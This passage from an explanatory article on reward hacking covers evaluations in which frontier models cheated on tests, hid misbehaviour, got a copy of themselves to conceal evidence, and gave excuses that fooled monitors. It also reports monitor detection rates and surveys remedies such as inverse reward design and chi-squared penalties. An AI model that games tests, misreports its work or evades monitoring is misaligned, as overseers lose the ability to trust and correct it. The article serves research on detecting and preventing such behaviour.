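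Counting the cheating runs as successes measures the visible score. Counting them as failures measures how often the model did the task properly, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. In *EvilGenie*, for instance, Gemini once tampered with the test program even though its solution was correct. Discarding the runs would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly when it is struggling to solve the task properly. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

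METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### What transcripts show about motive

Some transcripts are hard to explain if the agent didn't know that its behaviour was unwanted. In one protein-design episode from *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the submission, but its next command opened the file. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI described incidents to METR that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. An agent would have little reason to hide what it did if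 it had no idea anyone would object.

Claude Opus 5 behaved like the points maximiser in the two-move game, which could predict that it would lose and still compare only points. But one transcript doesn't show that the model was comparing only scores. The sentence about not looking may have had little influence on the next command.

A transcript can show what information an agent had, what it wrote, and what it did in what order, but not whether its written reasons caused its actions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned ways to score highly more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether these models thought about scoring more or only wrote down what earlier versions had thought but not written.

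An agent's written reasons can also be misleading. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 contradicted the specification in a way that matched the altered test, and justified this as "backward compatibility". Another language model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

A model that doesn't mention cheating may still know that it cheated. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026), AISI found that the models often didn't reason about cheating in their written thoughts and didn't reliably report it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested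 for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. A model that denies wrongdoing might be hiding what it knows, or it might sincerely consider the shortcut allowed.

Automated monitors depend heavily on what the agent writes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results from a dataset in which researchers had told agents to cheat. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, language-model judges caught 82% of the cheating runs when they could see both that instruction and the agent's reasoning. They caught 62% when the instruction and explicit references to cheating had been edited out, and 44% when the agent's own text was blank. The actions alone therefore contain some evidence of cheating, but an agent that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch.

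We also can't infer much about an agent's motive from whether it suspects a test. In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 75% of the episodes where they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62% of the others. This difference doesn't show that suspicion encouraged cheating, because finding a planted shortcut gives an agent both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

Controlled changes to the task, such as adding or removing a supervisor in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, give better evidence than a model's account of itself. The one-sentence change to the chess prompt shows that Astra's behaviour depends on how the task is described. It doesn't show whether the new sentence changed what Astra thought the user wanted, or how much any such change affected its choice.

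METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model that showed far fewer signs of misconduct might be more honest, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that outside evaluators couldn't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

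## Tests of remedies

A remedy for objective error has to add something that the proxy lacks, which could be evidence about how the designer came to write the reward, a limit on unfamiliar behaviour, or a range of other rewards that might be the true one. Watching an agent for signs of cheating, training it more or searching deeper isn't enough, because none of these changes what the agent optimises. An overseer could also supply what is missing, though McCormack argues that an overseer of his dice game would have the same trouble as the players.

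### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence about anything absent from them. Their agent therefore uses the written reward as evidence about the true one.

Suppose that a list of features $\phi$ describes each route a robot can take, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and that a list of weights $w$ gives the value of each feature. The route is then worth $w\cdot\phi$. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy and $\tilde\phi$ the features of the route that the robot would take in training if it followed that proxy. The robot assumes that the designer usually picks a proxy that leads to good behaviour in training:

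$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\sum_v \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi_v)}.$$

The sum covers every proxy $v$ that the designer could have written, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing. Multiplying this expression by the prior probability of $w$, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the probability of each possible true reward.

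For example, suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route of equal length, and the grass route includes three grass cells. The designer can write a proxy that prefers dirt or one that prefers grass, and chooses the first. Let $\beta$ be 1. If the true reward for each grass cell is −1, the designer would make this choice with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%. If it is +1, the probability is about 5%. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to these two rewards would therefore assign about 95% to −1 after seeing the designer's choice.

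The training map has no lava, so neither proxy would have led the robot across it. The designer's choice would therefore have been equally likely whatever lava is worth, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. Suppose the robot considers values of −20, 0 and +20 points for lava equally likely. On a new map, it can reach its target in three steps by crossing one lava cell or in seven steps on dirt, and it loses a point for each step.

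| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with one lava cell | −23 | −3 | 17 | −3 |
| Long, on dirt | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. It takes the long route only if it also plans cautiously, for instance by comparing the worst cases, which are −23 for the lava and −7 for the long route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with risk-averse planning.

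"Inverse Reward Design" reports that, in a gridworld called Lavaland, a robot that combined inference about the designer's intended reward with risk-averse planning did substantially better than an agent that took the proxy reward literally. The robot avoided lava even when the designer had built no lava detector and it had to work from raw observations. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, one indicating grass and the other a target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

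The inference takes a lot of computation because the sum requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of those proxies, or by treating the designer's proxy as a set of demonstrations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each training environment. Each proxy then only has to work in its own environment, and the robot combines the evidence from all of them.

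Inverse reward design relies on the proxy reward working in the environment the designer had in mind. The CoastRunners reward failed on the course where OpenAI used it. If the agent took that course as the training environment, it would count circling in the lagoon as evidence that the designer wanted it to circle. It could avoid this only if it knew that the designer had imagined a course without the reappearing targets. The same problem arises with a points reward written for a game where points are a poor guide to winning.

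In assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, the agent keeps learning about the objective from a person while it works. In the earlier choice between X and Y, an agent that sees only the visible reward can guarantee no more than 1/2. If it can ask someone who knows which option counts, and asking lowers its payoff by 0.1, it gets 0.9 in both versions of the game. If the person answers correctly only 80% of the time, it gets 0.7 on average. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, objects that assistance games require strong assumptions about human rationality. They also require a person who knows more about the objective than the agent can learn from the visible reward.

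### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach accepts the proxy but limits how far the agent may pursue it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

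Average speed in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation fits this definition. When people drive normally, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. That correlation breaks down when cars stop on the slip road and never merge, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, all divided by $r$. If $G$ is the true gain and $g$ the proxy gain, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

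$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how different the two policies are. Each state and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. $\chi^2$ is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is zero if the policies behave identically and large if the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does.

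In the version of the two-move game where LL scores 5, RL scores 4 and the other lines score 0, only RL wins. If the base policy picks a line at random, the correlation between points and winning is 0.44.

| Policy | Average points | Win rate guaranteed by the bound | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.25 | 25% | 25% |
| LL 56%, RL 44% | 4.56 | 35% | 44% |
| Always LL | 5 | None | 0% |

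An agent that maximises the bound instead of the points stops at roughly the middle policy, where the early-stopping rule also ended training. With the original scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the correlation is slightly negative, so points don't qualify as a proxy.

A better proxy allows a stronger guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can never exceed $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which increases with $r$. This holds even though dividing by $r$ seems to favour poor proxies, and even though they write that the bound decreases as $r$ rises.

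### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks, the tomato-watering gridworld and a language model. In the diabetes task, they used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. For the language model, they used a small model of human preferences for the proxy reward and a larger one for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands.

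| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with the usual penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with the $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

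Without a penalty, optimising the proxy gave very poor results in all five tasks. The $\chi^2$ penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato gridworld, the penalised agent beat the one trained on the true reward. The latter had no objective error, so its shortfall was due to optimisation error.

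The penalty commonly used in training language models compares only the actions that the new and base policies choose in each state, so it can miss a gradual change. For example, giving a patient slightly less insulin each time barely alters the actions, but it can eventually push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty also rises slowly. If the new policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, the usual penalty depends on the logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6, whereas the $\chi^2$ penalty depends on the ratio itself.

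The table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, so the methods may perform worse in practice.

The bound is sometimes uninformative. If the base policy already earns as much proxy reward as possible, the bound never rises above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the bound is zero or less for every policy it covers. In such an environment, the bound keeps an agent safe but gives it no incentive to improve on the base policy.

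The bound covers only policies that stick to moves the base policy sometimes makes, which creates a further problem in deterministic games. Against a fixed opponent, a base policy that never randomises always plays the same line, and any other line includes a move it never makes. The bound then covers only the base policy. To get a useful guarantee, the designer needs a base policy that sometimes plays the winning line by chance.

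### Planning for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan directly for all the rewards that could be the true one. Their agent considers every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. They found a formula for that worst case, so the agent doesn't have to search through the rewards. In the same notation as before, it guarantees that

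$$G \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the two-move example, this gives a much better guarantee. The method selects the policy that plays LL 5/9 of the time and RL otherwise. The formula guarantees this policy a win rate of 44%, which is exactly what it achieves. But the designer has to supply $r$, and one who believed that points and winning had a correlation of 0.99 would get a player that always chose LL and never won.

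Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same five environments, with five training runs for each. They chose $r$ without using the true reward, taking the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Their method had better worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, their general method had the highest average return and the least variation.

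Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how far the agent had moved from the base policy's behaviour. Both methods train a second network to make these estimates. Liu and colleagues found that the original method had trained this network too little, so the agent still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer reduced those visits and improved the original method too, but required more computation.

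The worst-case comparison favours the new method because that method optimises worst-case return. The comparison also excludes any episode in which the agent did something the base policy never does, because nothing limits how bad the true reward could be there, so the scores leave out the least predictable behaviour. Liu and colleagues do report how often such episodes occurred.

### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

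Singha's method looks for signs that a reward is unreliable. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from three simulated people. If $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement among them and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among the raters, each action's score under the default settings is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}.$$

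In the main test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a goal worth 10 points. Three trap squares give 4 points per visit, although the true objective penalises them. An ordinary learner, DQN, visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. Three more cautious methods, which restrict the agent's actions or how fast it changes but still treat the reward as correct, did no better. Singha's agent made 274 visits, 93.6% fewer than DQN, but training took two to three times as much computation.

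On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Trap visits fell only from 16.2 to 13.5 when the method estimated disagreement among the value estimates and among the raters but did not act on either. They fell to 4 when it discounted for disagreement among the value estimates alone, to 9 when it discounted for disagreement among the raters alone, and to about zero when it discounted for both.

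The simulated raters made the task easier. The third rater's noise was five times as large on the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement among the raters indicated which squares the agent needed to avoid. According to the appendix, all three ratings also centred on the true reward, so an agent could have identified the traps by averaging them. The main text, however, describes the second rater as partly deceived by the traps. Real people might instead agree that a misleading reward looks good.

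The agent also seems to have avoided the traps without doing its task. It loses 0.1 points per step, so walking straight to the goal in 18 steps would earn about 8.2 points, but Singha's agent averaged 1.23. Singha attributes the low average to the agent avoiding the traps, but an agent can avoid them and still reach the goal.

Some of the reported figures conflict. Singha gives both 10 and 274 trap visits for the same grid over the last 100 episodes. On the smaller grid, the agent's observed return is 9.1 and its true return is −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but Singha reports a difference of 3.2. An agent would get a true return of −4.0 if it wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap.

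The discounted reward may not remove the objective error. With the noise levels in the appendix, the raters disagree by about 0.6 on a trap, which reduces its reward from 4 points to 2.5. The ordinary learner visited traps about 43 times per episode, which at 2.5 points each would still earn more than 100 points, compared with 10 for the goal. Unless the value estimates also kept disagreeing, the best policy for the discounted reward would still collect from the traps. Singha's agent may have avoided them partly because it was slow to learn.

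### When the true reward is not on the list

Considering several rewards helps only if they include the true one or something close to it. Suppose the player in the original two-move game thinks the designer might care about points or winning, and divides the points by 5 to put both on the same scale.

| Line of play | Worth if points count | Worth if winning counts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
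| LL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| RR | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious player chooses RL and wins. But if the player considered only rewards that rise with points, such as points themselves or the square of points, LL would be the best line under all of them, and the player would lose however cautious it was.

Inverse reward design starts from a prior over possible true rewards, so a reward with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the designer does. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) places almost no restriction on the set of possible rewards, but it still needs a prior over that set and so has the same weakness.

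Liu and colleagues observed a milder version of the problem. One variant of their method considers only weighted sums of known features. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omits political cost, this variant did best when the test rewards used only the proxy's features, but did worse when they included features it hadn't seen in training. The general method's performance hardly changed. That method can account for an unlisted feature if the agent's state description records it. If the description omits the feature, as in state aliasing, no reward based on that description can depend on it.

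Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee fails if the assumed correlation is wrong. For a learner that picks among the three dice at random, the correlation between top and bottom faces is −1. If the designer assumed 0.9, the method would steer the learner towards the Lure. Singha's method fails on the same dice for lack of disagreement. The rewards for the top faces contain no noise, so all the estimates and raters can give the same wrong score.

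### Can an overseer see what the agent misses?

In PSDG, McCormack argues that a human overseer has the same problem as the player, since both see the same conspicuous top faces during the draft. The rules are public and there is no time pressure, but the overseer still has to work out how each choice of side face affects the gifts, the second scoring and the tiebreak. McCormack concludes that care is not enough without an analysis comparable to the solver's.

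He is right about an overseer who watches only the tops and the visible score. That person can't distinguish positions that differ only in their side faces, and has no reason to object when the player collects points. But in the dice game the side faces and the way to win are both visible, and an overseer who knows them can search ahead, as the solver does. Six grey dice with four possible side faces allow fewer than three million drafts, and the gifts raise the number of complete lines to at most about 425 million, which is far too many for a person at a table but manageable for a computer.

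The overseer therefore needs more computation, which the solver can supply, whereas a points maximiser has the wrong objective. Both might approve the same bad pick, but only the overseer would change the decision after seeing the solver's result.

Timing matters as well. Players can't take back a draft pick, so the overseer has to check each one before the player makes it.

McCormack makes a similar point about investigations after a game. The final dice don't show which other picks were possible or what they would have led to. But an investigator with a record of the moves could find the mistake by running the solver on each position in turn and looking for where the value of the game drops for the player who moved. McCormack says he is only pointing out that investigating some failures requires more than the final position, and is not arguing against such investigations.

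### Whether a cheap detector is possible

An automatic monitor might warn players about irrevocable mistakes without running a full search. McCormack writes that a reliable monitor that needs little computation and works in every position "may simply be unbuildable", because recognising a trap can take as much foresight as avoiding it. He adds that this does not prove such a monitor is impossible, and that partial detectors could still be useful.

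Such a detector exists for one of the game's irrevocable choices. Under the printed rules, a monitor could use the cost ranking to flag any gift that isn't the cheapest, without searching further moves. It could likewise use the nim-sum to detect every mistake in normal-play Nim. Someone first had to prove that these tests are correct, but applying them takes very little work.

Nobody has published a comparable rule for choosing dice in the draft. McCormack expects simple warning signs, such as repeated numbers, to miss some traps and raise false alarms. This is plausible, but he has not tested any detector. The solver could easily be used to test one by counting its missed traps and false alarms over the 5,000 published openings.

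He also compares the problem to Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no single algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. McCormack presents this as an informal analogy and acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply to his game. The game is finite, so backward induction can always decide whether a position is a trap. Rice's theorem doesn't address the open question of how much computation a correct answer needs.

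### Where the overseer argument still holds

McCormack's argument has more force in games that nobody can search to the end. An overseer of a Go program can't calculate whether every move is sound, but can still be useful without a perfect solver if their mistakes tend to differ from the program's. People could easily handle the circular groups that KataGo misjudged, for example. An overseer can also test a fixed policy by playing against it, as the attackers did. Finding a way to beat the policy from a position it should win proves that it has a weakness, but it may still have one if the overseer finds no such win.

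The argument is strongest when the overseer doesn't know what decides the outcome. In the PSDG FAQ, McCormack distinguishes domains with known rules and an exact solver, those with known rules but no solver, and those where the rules are incomplete. In the last group, he expects tests and audits to turn up possible problems but not to measure exactly how much harm they do. The dice game can't demonstrate this difficulty, because its rulebook states how to win.

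An overseer who sees only the visible reward is in the same position as the learner choosing between X and Y. Watching the score more closely can't help, and several overseers watching it have no more information than one. The overseer needs evidence other than the score. For a coding agent, that could mean running the finished program on work its users need done, instead of counting the tests it passed.
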